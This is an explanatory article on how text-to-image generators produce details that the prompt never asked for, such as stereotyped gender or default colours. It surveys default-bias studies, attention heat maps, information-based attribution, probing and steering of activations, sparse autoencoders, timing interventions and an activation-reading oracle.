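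The neutral prompts gave the stereotype in 52% of images and its opposite in 5%. These rates don't apply to prompts in general, because the team chose the scenes from 4,705 candidates for their tendency to produce stereotypes. Some of that tendency was luck, since only 66% of a sample of scenes that had leaned towards the stereotype did so again when the researchers tried new seeds.

Qwen-Image drew a man in every image that Dai and colleagues sampled for "a woman mover helping with relocation", so a user who gets a male mover can't assume that asking for a woman would have produced one. In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for its opposite 54%. The model drew the stereotype anyway in 31% of the images made for those opposite requests. Dai and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, so it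 doesn't prove that a strong default causes the failures. But it is a good reason to run the alternative prompt before saying what it would have produced.

Defaults also depend on the scene. Using Stable Diffusion 3 this time, Dai and colleagues found that bare prompts ("a photo of" followed by the subject) were a poor guide to how the model drew the same subject in a scene. Someone who wants to know about a doctor holding flowers would need to test that prompt, because results for "a photo of a doctor" may not apply.

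If the model doesn't recognise a word, it may produce a stock picture. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that Midjourney did this with "kinkku", the Finnish word for ham. The same motifs returned even when the researchers asked for cubism or oil on canvas. In such a case the word affects the picture only because the model can't interpret it, so a user won't find a connection between ham and the picture.

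Defaults can change when a company replaces its model with a faster one. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 accelerated image models with the five slower models they were meant to replace. Most of the fast models took four denoising steps, while the slow ones took about 30. The prompts named 48 everyday objects, including flowers, without giving a colour. The team phrased the prompt for each object in four ways, made 64 images per phrasing with each model, and labelled the main colour.

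Yin and colleagues measured the change as half the sum of the differences between the two sets of colour shares. As an invented example, suppose the slow model makes 40% of flowers yellow, 30% red and 30% white, and the fast one makes 60% yellow, 20% red and 20% white. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, and half their sum is 20 points, or 0.20. They then subtracted the difference that two samples from the slow model would show by chance. The adjusted changes ranged from 0.054 to 0.303. Some fast models produced fewer grey objects and more in warm colours, while another did the reverse. In five of the pairs, naming a colour in the prompt reduced the change by 74% to 90%.

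A user who used to get red flowers and now gets yellow ones may be seeing the effect of a new model, even though, as Yin and colleagues put it, "No individual image is incorrect." Changing the seed or the prompt on that model alone could not reveal this. A change of model can also affect the gender balance of the people pictured. Across 32 occupation prompts, the gender imbalance was somewhat worse with the fast model Turbo than with the slow model, but practically unchanged with LCM, another fast model.

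Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, propose calling such details hallucinations, the usual word for things a language model makes up. They define attribute hallucination as giving an object a property that the prompt doesn't imply, such as when "a doctor" consistently produces a man in a white coat. They have similar categories for added objects, such as a rider when the prompt mentioned only a horse, and for added relations, such as a man walking a dog when the prompt only mentioned both. They argue that current tests check whether a picture contains what the user asked for but overlook what the model added, and so can miss biases in those additions.

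That is a fair criticism of the tests, but the definition is too broad. Flowers in a colour photograph have to be some colour, so by that definition any picture made from the word "flowers" would contain a hallucination. The term also suggests a mistake, such as a court case invented by a chatbot, but someone who asks for flowers should be prepared to get yellow ones. Kasaei and Rohban's examples are more convincing because they describe what a model does "consistently". If a hundred prompts for a doctor yield a hundred men, the pictures together reveal something objectionable, but no single one of them is a hallucination in any ordinary sense.

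### Scoring every word

An investigator can score every word instead of testing one suspected word. SMILE (Statistical Model-agnostic Interpretability with Local Explanations) does this without access to a model's internals. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) extends the method to language models and to image editors, which change an existing picture according to a written instruction.

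The program first writes variations of the instruction that keep some words and drop others, and runs the editor on each. It then measures how far each result differs from the original result, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of work it would take to rearrange one set of values into another. Variations closer to the original instruction get more weight. Finally, the program fits a simple formula to all the results:

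predicted change = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is missing, and the fitted θ for that word measures its influence. A heatmap of the instruction shows the most influential words in the darkest colour. For "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the editor InstructPix2Pix produced snowy scenes when "snowing" was present and other scenes when it wasn't, so a good score should pick out that word.

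A user could apply the same idea to a commercial product, but it would be slow, since Dehghani's tests typically used 30 or 60 variations to explain a single instruction. The scores also have the same problems as changing one word by hand. "Doctor" might score highly because removing it takes away the white coat and the hospital, even if the person's gender stays the same. And because the formula adds up the words' separate effects, it can't represent the case of the bearded doctor, where either word is enough to produce a man and only removing both makes a difference.

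## Mapping words to regions of the image

A heat map is meant to show which parts of the picture a chosen word affected, which a score for each word in the prompt doesn't show. It colours each region according to how strongly the generator used the word in producing that region. In the doctor picture, the map for "flowers" should be brightest over the bouquet.

Making these maps requires access to the model's activations, so users of ChatGPT or Midjourney can't make them. People who run an open model such as Stable Diffusion can make them with free software. PromptCharm, a research interface, shows people such maps as they revise their prompts.

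### The cross-attention formula

Hertz and colleagues write cross-attention, which gives each region a mixture of information from the prompt's tokens, as

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = MV

For each region, Q contains a query, which is a list of d numbers computed from the picture so far. For each token, K contains a key of the same length, and V contains a value, which is the information the token can pass on. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how well they match, and dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. Softmax then turns each region's scores into weights that add up to 1.

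Suppose three words get scores of 2, 1 and 0 in one region. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A word's weights across all the regions form its attention map.

The first version of Stable Diffusion has 128 attention heads, which are copies of this calculation, each with its own learned settings. Each head produces one of these maps for each word at every denoising step, so a picture made in 30 steps involves 3,840 maps per word.

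### Combining the maps

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, introduced a way to combine them into one. Their method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), needs only one run:

1. Generate the picture and record the chosen word's weight in every region, for each head, layer and denoising step.
2. Enlarge every map to the size of the picture, because some layers work on coarser grids than others.
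3. Add up the enlarged maps over all heads, layers and steps.
4. If a sharp outline is needed, keep only the pixels that reach a set fraction of the map's highest value. A fraction of 0.4 worked best.

To test the maps, Tang and colleagues made 100 pictures from ordinary captions and 100 from captions whose nouns they had swapped at random. They outlined the named objects by hand and scored each map by dividing the area it shared with the outline by the total area the two covered. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 78, the score is 78/122, or about 64%. For 80 common kinds of object, DAAM averaged 64.8% on the ordinary captions and 60.8% on the swapped ones. Marking the whole picture would have scored about 20%. CLIPSeg, a program designed to outline objects, scored 78.6% and 74.6%.

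Words such as "running" have no clear outline, so the team also asked people to rate maps from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.2, with nouns, verbs and adjectives scoring higher than numbers and adverbs. The raters didn't know what the network had computed, so they could judge only whether a map was plausible, and Tang and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate plausibility. Comparing maps with outlines is a stricter test, but it shows only that the map for "flowers" falls on the flowers, which could happen even if the word had little to do with why they appeared.

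The maps can be more informative when a picture goes wrong. Stable Diffusion often drew only one animal when asked for "a giraffe and a zebra". Across 1,000 prompts that named two things, it drew both 52% of the time when they belonged to the same category and 61% when they didn't. It drew both at most 36% of the time when the two words' maps overlapped heavily, compared with more than 70% when they overlapped little. If a user sees both maps on the same animal, the overlap probably explains why the other animal is missing.

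An adjective in a prompt often affects more of the picture than the object it describes. In a picture of a rusty shovel in a clean shed, the map for "rusty" covered much of the shed, and the shed didn't look clean. When Tang and colleagues kept the layout fixed and changed "rusty" to "wooden", the shed turned wooden too. So if a prompt asks for yellow flowers and the doctor's coat comes out cream, it is worth checking whether the map for "yellow" covers the coat.

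Adding up all the heads can hide useful differences between them. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) asked for a mouse and other office objects on a desk and got both an animal and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both. A map made from only the 30 heads most associated with animals picked out the animal, and one made from the 30 most associated with electronics picked out the device. On 100 pictures of animals, choosing 30 heads raised the outline score from 75.4% to 77.7%. The gain seems to depend on the number of heads, because choosing 20 or 40 did worse than using all 128 at the same threshold.

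Adding up the steps also hides when a word's map settled. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, built an interface that shows DAAM maps step by step. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 60 prompts and 16 seeds per prompt. A timeline shows how spread out each word's attention is, measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the word's attention in each region. H is about 1.39 when four regions have equal shares and zero when one region has all the attention. Users can also see where the attention for two words overlaps and which word's is stronger in each region. In the late maps for "a red apple on a wooden table", the attention for "apple" was on the fruit, and the attention for "table" was spread across the surface below it. Maps changed most in the early steps and little near the end.

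Eight people tried the interface and generally found it useful. Most of them correctly reported four phases in one example, but Xiao and Legrady had chosen to divide the process into four, so this shows only that people could read the display. Xiao and Legrady also warn that users may take the maps as proof of what caused the picture.

### Changing the maps

Changing the maps during generation gives better evidence about causes. Hertz and colleagues did this with Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method tested on Google's Imagen model. The method runs two prompts from the same seed and replaces the second run's attention maps with those from the first. The new words still supply their own values, so they can change what appears while the old maps control where it appears.

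When "lemon cake" was changed to other kinds of cake and the original picture's maps were transferred, the new cakes kept the original's shape and position. With the same seed but no transferred maps, the pictures had little in common with the original. Transferring only the maps for "butterfly" kept the butterfly while its surroundings changed. Multiplying the map for "fluffy" by a larger or smaller number made a ball more or less fluffy.

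These edits show that attention maps help determine the layout and the strength of some features. The maps can even override the prompt. When the researchers changed "bicycle" to "car" but kept the old maps through every step, the model drew another bicycle. However, Prompt-to-Prompt changes each head's map separately at each step, while DAAM displays the sum of those maps, so the experiment doesn't show that the brightest part of a DAAM map is where the word had the most effect.

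### Attention and influence

The weight a word receives is only part of what it contributes, because the formula multiplies each weight by the word's value vector. In the example with three words, suppose the second word's vector is five times as long as the others:

| Word | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flowers" | 0.67 | 1 | about 0.7 |
| "doctor" | 0.24 | 5 | about 1.2 |
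| "photo" | 0.09 | 1 | about 0.1 |

A heat map would link this region mainly to "flowers", although "doctor" contributed the most.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that BERT, a language model, often gave large weights to a marker that separates passages of text, but the marker's vectors were so short that it contributed little. A fivefold difference in length would be unusual, since lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average. In the most variable attention head, though, the longest vector was about 13 times the shortest. Even these lengths don't fully determine a word's influence, because two contributions can cancel each other out and later layers can change the result.

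A word can also be unnecessary because the rest of the prompt implies it. In *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited a picture of a woman in a hospital bed by removing "bed" from the prompt. The attention map had highlighted the bed, but the bed stayed in the picture, apparently because the word "hospital" was enough to imply it.

### What a word's map leaves out

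The text encoder may mix information from different words before cross-attention begins. *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) tested this by encoding a whole prompt, blanking out every token except those of one word or phrase, and generating a picture from what remained. For "a pool by a table", the token "pool" alone produced a pool table. With "chair" in place of "table", it produced a swimming pool. A map for "pool" would show where the token's information went, but not that some of it came from "table".

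Such mixing occurred in only about 11% of the 15,950 pairs of words and phrases examined. In "a green dog", for example, the token "dog" carried no information about green. A long phrase can cause a different problem, because one token may carry its whole meaning. "Gate" was enough to produce the Golden Gate Bridge, so averaging the maps for every word in the phrase could obscure the useful one.

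Some of the prompt's information is in tokens that aren't words. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, "a photo of a doctor holding flowers" leaves most of the 77 token positions to markers and padding. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) reports an experiment that replaced one prompt's end marker with another's. The objects took their shape from the second prompt, although some details, such as a blue colour, still came from the first prompt's words. The attention maps for those words also took on that shape, so a map can outline an object that its word didn't produce. *Padding Tone* (2025) describes a way to check the padding by blanking out the real words and seeing what the padding produces by itself.

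If neither the user nor a rewriter put "yellow" in the prompt, M has no weights for it, so a yellow detail can't be mapped this way. *BiasMap* (2025), a study of social bias, uses a technique that can map any concept. The program encodes an extra word, such as "yellow" or "man", and calculates how well each region's queries match the word's key, without changing the picture. But a word that wasn't in the prompt can't have caused anything in the picture, so the map shows only where the model's activations match the concept, which the user can usually see by looking.

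Even a perfect map for "flowers" wouldn't explain why the flowers are yellow. With another seed, the generator could put red flowers in the same place, with nearly the same map.

### Measuring influence more directly

Kong and colleagues' alternative to attention starts with a finished picture and adds noise to it. The network guesses the noise twice, once with the full prompt and once with a word left out. If the guesses differ in a region, the word gives the network information about that region. The amount of information about region j is

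iⱼ = ½ ∫ E[(guess with the word − guess without it)ⱼ²] dα

where α sets the noise level and E is an average over different samples of noise. Both guesses are about the same picture, so the scene can't change along with the word, as it can when a user re-runs an edited prompt.

In tests that removed words from prompts, the information score had a correlation of 0.34 with how much the picture changed, compared with 0.24 for attention. Both are weak predictors, accounting for about 12% and 6% of the variation. Removing words that carried little information had small effects, as the theory predicts, but removing words that carried a lot sometimes changed the whole picture in ways that neither measure captured.

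The information maps were slightly worse than attention at outlining objects in real photographs, scoring 33.6% compared with 35.4%, partly because they highlighted distinctive details such as faces. Combining the two raised the score to 42.8%. Kong and colleagues suggest their method could work with models available only through an API, but the API would have to return the network's noise predictions as well as finished pictures.

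Dewan, Zawar and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, extend this approach to pairs of words. They divide the information that two words give about a picture into four parts:

total = redundancy + unique to word 1 + unique to word 2 + synergy

Redundancy is information that two words both provide, and synergy is information that appears only when they occur together. "Baseball" and "bat" have high synergy because together they indicate a piece of sports equipment, not an animal. In a picture where a giraffe had a cow's face, "cow" was largely redundant, and removing the word changed little. Attention maps had wrongly marked "cow" as important.

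Dewan and colleagues also paired 188 occupations with "male" and "female" in Stable Diffusion 2.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, "doctor" had a redundancy of 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female", while "teacher" had 0.098 with "male" and 0.419 with "female". This suggests that "doctor" already supplies much of the information that "male" would add, which fits the user's picture of a male doctor. The 0.871 is not the share of the model's doctors who are men, which could only be established by counting pictures made from the plain prompt. The calculation also uses BERT to estimate how common each word is, so BERT may account for some of the difference between the "male" and "female" scores.

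The method requires access to the model. The researchers used 50 samples for each estimate and compared only two words or phrases at a time, so investigating a long revised prompt would take many comparisons.

Researchers can also build a generator whose output is easier to divide among the words. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, rebuilt Stable Diffusion's denoising network from B-cos layers, which leave out the constants that ordinary layers add. For any particular prompt, such a network ideally reduces to a single multiplication:

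output = W(x) x

Here x is the encoded prompt and W(x) is a table of multipliers that depends on x. The output is a sum with one part for each token, and a token's relevance score is the size of its part relative to the total. The team skipped the text encoder's mixing of tokens and blocked the padding, so each part belongs to a single token.

For "a penguin with green hat", the words "penguin", "green" and "hat" scored higher than "a" and "with". When the model left out a shark that the prompt asked for, "shark" scored only 0.18%. Software could use a score that low to trigger another attempt, though a person can see that the shark is missing without it.

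The B-cos design produces a much weaker generator. Its pictures are 64 by 64 pixels, and it was trained on 100,000 images of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. Bernold and colleagues report that the design lowers image quality. The division among words is also inexact, because the half-finished picture and the step number affect the result too. B-cos networks are a promising idea for research, but this one isn't a practical choice for making a picture of a doctor.

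### Newer generators

Many newer open models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, don't have a separate cross-attention stage. They put image regions and text tokens in one list and let every item draw on every other. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) divides the resulting attention weights into four blocks: image drawing on image, image on text, text on image, and text on text. The image-on-text block works much like cross-attention.

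Maps from this block located objects more precisely than those from SDXL, an open model with the older design, but the block's maps were noisier in larger models. Shin and colleagues got cleaner maps by smoothing them and using only the five layers that best matched object outlines across 100 prompts. *Seg4Diff* (2025) also reports a strong match between words and regions in one layer, the ninth.

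As the token for "flowers" passes through the model's layers, it takes in information from the image, so a map for "flowers" from a late layer may no longer reflect the word alone.

Evidence from editing is also harder to interpret. Shin and colleagues could keep a picture's layout by copying only the self-attention weights, which connect image regions to each other and involve no words. A successful edit of this kind therefore doesn't show that the word maps control the layout. The researchers used the word maps to mark the area they wanted to edit.

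*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) improved the maps by adding words that take information from the image but can't affect it. The method compares the outputs of attention, which include the value vectors, instead of only the weights. On 4,276 photographs, its maps scored 71.0% at outlining the main object, while ordinary attention maps scored 59.9% with Flux and DAAM scored 64.6% with SDXL. In photographs with several kinds of object, it scored 51.4% and ordinary Flux attention scored 27.0%. The added words don't have to be in the prompt, so the method can map "yellow" or "man" even when the prompt doesn't include them, but it can't show that either idea caused anything.

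Maps remain less reliable for small, partly hidden or rare objects. *ELBO-T2IAlign* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this partly to training data, where such objects are scarce. When a picture contains several objects, the ones the model associates most strongly with the image tend to get the brightest maps. The paper's correction estimates the strength of each association and boosts the weaker ones, which improved the outlines with both older and newer model designs. Without this correction, a small bunch of flowers beside a large doctor might barely show up on the map, even if the word "flowers" was the reason they were in the picture.

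## Reading the model's internal state

A heat map for "yellow" can't explain yellow flowers that nobody asked for, but the colour must still come from somewhere in the model's calculation. Researchers have studied the activations of open models to find which layers contain a detail such as "yellow", at which denoising step it becomes fixed, and how the network represents it.

### Finding the layer

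Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked at details that the prompt leaves open. One of their examples is "a photo of flowers", but most of their measurements concern the gender, age and race of people drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5. For gender, the procedure was:

1. Generate pictures from open prompts such as "a photo of a person", and record the activations of each layer at each denoising step, averaged over the regions of the image.
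2. Have a separate program label each finished picture as a man or a woman.
3. For each layer and step, train a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations alone.
4. Rank the layers by how often their probes are right.

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of a man = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

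Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training determines w and b. A probe this simple can do little computation, so if it succeeds, the layer must already contain the information in an accessible form.

The probes were most accurate near the middle of the network. They were generally more accurate on activations taken just after self-attention, where regions of the image exchange information, than on those taken just after cross-attention. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the noise contains scattered hints, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, and that self-attention makes them consistent. This explanation makes sense for "a photo of a person", which doesn't indicate gender. It is less certain for "a photo of a doctor", because Dewan and colleagues found that the word "doctor" already hints at a man.

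A layer can also contain information that the rest of the network never uses. The probes became clearly better than guessing only at around step 15, when the half-finished picture may already look like a man. A probe could detect that from any layer that processes the picture, even one that had nothing to do with making the person a man.

### Changing the activations

Steering is a way to check whether the network uses the information. It changes the activations during generation to see whether the picture changes as expected. Zaleska and colleagues took their steering directions from the probes:

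s = w / ‖w‖

H′ = H + αs

The first line scales the probe's weights to a length of 1, giving s. The second adds α times s to the layer's activations H. Suppose a layer had only two activations, 1 and 2, and the probe had weights of 3 and 4 and a constant of −8. The total is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 − 8 = 3, which gives a 95% probability of a man. The weights have a length of 5, so s is (0.6, 0.8). With α = −1, the activations become 0.4 and 1.2, the total falls to −2, and the probability drops to 12%. This step always changes the probe's probability, but the picture changes only if later layers respond to the same information.

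Steering the model's internal state reduced the gender bias in its pictures. The researchers steered two to four self-attention layers after the first 15 steps, choosing the direction at random for each batch so that the results would even out. They measured the remaining bias as the distance between the desired and actual shares of each group. For two genders and an even target, this distance is √2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of men. It fell from 0.564 in the original model, equivalent to a split of about 90 to 10, to 0.087 in the steered model, equivalent to about 56 to 44.

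| Discrepancy in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering by Zaleska and colleagues | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 |
| DiffLens, a rival steering method | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |

DiffLens did better than Zaleska and colleagues' method on gender and age, and also scored better for image quality on those two. Zaleska and colleagues' method did better on race, although two other methods beat both. Its pictures also matched the prompts slightly more closely than those from DiffLens. Zaleska and colleagues' claim to offer the best balance is therefore debatable.

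Comparing self-attention with cross-attention is more relevant to explaining pictures. Steering the network after self-attention reduced the gender discrepancy to 0.085, while steering the same parts of the network after cross-attention reduced it only to 0.365. This is good evidence that the activations after self-attention affect gender. But when the researchers retrained layers instead of steering them, changing cross-attention reduced the age and race discrepancies, while changing self-attention reduced the race discrepancy less and slightly increased the age discrepancy. So their description of self-attention as the "true locus" of these choices goes further than the results.

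Successful steering shows that a direction can change an outcome, but not that it produced the original outcome. Someone can turn yellow flowers red in an image editor without learning how they became yellow. Another of the team's experiments illustrates the problem. They asked SDXL for "a photo of the USA president" and steered 100 pictures towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 layers with the best probes succeeded 83% of the time, but steering 20 random layers succeeded 51% of the time. Steering all 70 self-attention layers succeeded most often, at 91%, but damaged the pictures.

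The best place to steer can also vary from prompt to prompt. Prakash and colleagues trained a small add-on to put spectacles on characters drawn by SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. It worked in the early part of the network for Simba, the cartoon lion, but worked best in the late part for the pirate Jack Sparrow. Strong enough steering can probably produce spectacles from several places in the network, which seems more likely than the model having a separate place for each character's spectacles.

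Zaleska and colleagues also tested whether the network represents a man the same way when the prompt doesn't ask for one. They trained probes to tell whether activations came from the prompt "a photo of a man" or from "a photo of a person" in runs that happened to produce a man. The probes were right 62% of the time on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 71% for women, 89% for younger people and 57% for sad people. The researchers conclude that the model uses different mechanisms in the two cases. That may be so, but the pictures might also differ in clothing or pose, and a probe could detect that. The difference mattered little for steering. Probes trained on prompts that named the gender reduced the discrepancy to 0.087, and probes trained on open prompts reduced it to 0.089. Still, a user who adds "yellow" to the prompt and gets a similar picture can't assume that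 the model produced the colour the same way both times.

### Finding the step

To find out when a detail becomes fixed, researchers can change the prompt while the picture is forming. Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, measured how late such a change still works. For the flowers, their method would go like this:

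1. Find seeds for which "a photo of a doctor holding flowers" doesn't produce yellow flowers.
2. Run each seed up to a chosen step, change "flowers" to "yellow flowers", and let the program finish the picture.
3. Ask a vision-language model whether the flowers are yellow.
4. Repeat this for every step and plot the share of seeds for which the change worked.

The researchers did this for about 800 combinations of concept and setting, with 100 seeds each. They measured time from 1, when the picture is pure noise, to 0, when it is finished. τ₅₀ is the latest point at which adding the concept still works half the time. For accessories in SDXL, τ₅₀ was 0.41, so a user could wait until 59% of the scale had passed before asking for glasses and still have an even chance of getting them.

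The same broad order appeared in all five models the researchers tested. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour became fixed early. A person's age and gender generally followed around the middle, and accessories came later. The colour result may not apply to flowers, because they tested it on tables. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, which use a newer method called rectified flow, fixed most details earlier than the other three models. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, τ₅₀ was 0.69 for physical traits and 0.53 for accessories.

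The setting also mattered in SDXL, and the model could generally add something later if it suited the scene. A request for medical scrubs could come later if the person was in a hospital than if they were on a street, and the reverse was true for a suit. A baby could be added later at a playground than at a bus stop. The step at which "yellow" stops working might therefore be different for sunflowers and roses.

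Park, Chun and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Networks May Determine Major Properties of Their Outputs Early*, changed one attribute in the prompt partway through generation, for example from a red apple to a green one. In Stable Diffusion 3, the original colour prevailed over the new one in 60% of pictures when the prompt changed after five of the 50 steps. For materials, the change had to come after more than 20 steps to reach the same level. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the original attribute typically began to prevail when the change came at around step 7 for colours and step 30 for materials.

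Park and colleagues think the timing may reflect bias, with these networks first settling the features they rely on most, much as people make snap judgements. The experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation. The broad areas of a picture form before the fine details, and an apple's colour covers a broad area, while the difference between wood and metal may depend on fine texture.

It is also unclear whether a detail becomes fixed at a single moment. Görgün and colleagues ran their test in reverse, starting with a concept in the prompt and removing it partway through. Removal usually stopped working much earlier than insertion did. For example, flowers might stay yellow even if "yellow" was removed from the prompt after a few steps, but adding "yellow" to a prompt for "flowers" could still change their colour much later. The researchers treat removal as a less reliable measure, partly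 because the result depends on whether the prompts contain opposites, such as night and morning. But the gap between the two results suggests these tests measure how one instruction competes with another. If the original prompt didn't mention colour, there was no such competition, and the flowers may have turned yellow earlier or later than either test would suggest.

This method requires control over the denoising steps, though not access to activations. ChatGPT doesn't let users change the prompt at step 10 of generating a picture.

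### Breaking activations into features

A probe can find only what its maker decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns its own list of features, without labels, by rewriting activations as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Each f is a learned feature, a list of numbers as long as h. Each s is the strength of its feature in this part of the picture, and most strengths are zero. If training goes well, people can recognise what many features stand for. In an invented example, the largest terms for one region of the bouquet might be 3.1 × petals, 1.8 × yellow and 0.6 × soft light.

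Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo's activations from 1.5 million prompts. They chose four blocks of layers that strongly affect the picture and trained a separate autoencoder for each. The best versions had 5,120 features, of which at most 160 could be active in any one region. They switched a feature on by adding a multiple of it to the activations in part of the picture, and switched it off by subtracting it.

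They tested the features by moving them between pictures. In one example, they started two runs from the same noise, one for a cute pig with big eyes and one for a cute bunny with big eyes. They then replaced some of the features in the bunny's run with features from the region containing the pig, which produced an animal with traits of both. The team tried nine kinds of edit, such as changing a colour, a pose or a background. In eight of them, using the learned features came closer to the intended result than using individual neurons or a simple form of steering, when each method changed the picture by the same amount. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often just moved elsewhere in the picture.

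The features also suggest what different parts of the network do. Edits to colour, material, background and style relied mostly on a block near the end of SDXL Turbo, and edits to objects on the block before it. A search for "yellow" in this model would therefore start in the later block. An earlier block seemed to control composition when the researchers experimented by hand, but the edits they measured rarely used it. They present these roles as a preliminary hypothesis.

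Features can behave differently in a larger model. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX.1, which has 12 billion parameters. Switching on a feature for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". The researchers suspect that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it fits what the earlier layers have already produced. If so, a feature for yellow might change a bouquet but not a white coat.

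Feature names can be misleading. Shabalin and colleagues had one of Google's Gemini models describe the pictures in which a feature was strongest, with the active areas marked in blue. The model then judged whether other pictures fitted the description. A feature labelled "yellow" could respond to sunflowers instead, if most of the pictures happened to show them. The researchers warn that their procedure may base its descriptions on simple characteristics such as colour.

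The most useful test for explaining an existing picture is to switch a feature off. If the flowers are no longer yellow without the feature, it was needed for the colour. But these methods are better at adding things than at removing them. Surkov and colleagues had their weakest results with deletion, and Shabalin and colleagues could remove only small details, using much more complex prompts. Even when a feature is successfully switched off, the flowers may stay yellow because another feature is enough to make them yellow.

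### Following features across the steps

Sparse autoencoders usually describe one denoising step at a time. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, designed one for whole runs of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They took activations at six points in a 50-step run and predicted each set from the one before. These predictions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the later activations, so most of what a layer contains is left over from earlier. The researchers trained their autoencoder on the first set of activations and on what the predictions missed:

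rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the set of activations at point i, and Wᵢ and bᵢ produce the prediction. If "yellow" enters the activations between the second and third points and stays there, it should appear in r only once. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the whole run would find it again at every later point. In the new version, 64% of features had most of their effect between two neighbouring points, compared with 4% in the ordinary one.

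To test whether the features reveal when something changed, the researchers switched prompts at one of four known points, for example from a cat to a tiger, then estimated when the switch happened from the five features that had changed most. The estimate was right in 60% of 1,160 cases. The ordinary autoencoder was right in 25%, the same as guessing. As a check, the researchers also used the second prompt from the start, and the method correctly placed the change at the earliest possible point in 260 of 290 cases.

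This could help show when an unrequested detail appeared, but the researchers tested it only on changes they had introduced themselves. To use it on the yellow flowers, someone would need a second run to compare with the first. The autoencoder also reproduced only 47% of the variation in the original activations, so whatever made the flowers yellow might be in the part it missed. Yeung and colleagues say a feature's "meaning and causal role remain open".

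### Putting questions to the activations

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, November 2026) presents the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, a language model that answers questions about a picture before it is finished. It takes in the image generator's activations along with the question, and replies in ordinary language. For example, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is drawing a doctor with flowers, a researcher could ask what colour the flowers will be.

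The oracle combines Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, with a small network that condenses the activations from 1,024 regions into 64 tokens the language model can process. To train it, the researchers generated pictures from 500,000 prompts and had another AI model write about 2.5 million questions and answers. Some questions were about things the prompt had specified, and the others were about unrequested details, such as the colour of the letter in a picture made from the prompt "capital letter a". The researchers trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step run. Each took about nine days to train on one A100, a graphics processor that data centres use for AI.

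At step 6 the picture is still mostly noise, with a noise level of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers tested the oracle on 1,000 new pictures and compared it with three alternatives. One was the oracle without any activations, which could only guess from the question. Another was the oracle with activations from the wrong picture. The third was a vision-language model that looked at the best estimate of the finished picture available at that step. A Gemini model marked the answers:

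| Source of the answer at step 6 | Correct on requested details | Correct on unrequested details |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Activations from another picture | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Estimated picture | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Activations from this picture | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The difference between the last two rows shows that the activations contain information about the picture that is hard to see in the picture itself at that stage. On unrequested details, the oracle did better than a vision-language model that had both the prompt and the estimated picture, so it wasn't just working out the prompt and guessing the rest. Dahary and colleagues released a related study in October 2026. According to Yamamoto and colleagues, it found that at early steps the tokens on the text side of such a network also contain a lot of information about the final picture.

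The oracle's 66.6% accuracy should be compared with the 35.9% it got without seeing any activations. Even with them, it was wrong a third of the time, so a single answer about the flowers at step 6 isn't very reliable. Accuracy on unrequested details tended to rise at steps 13 and 21, but by then less of the run is left to predict.

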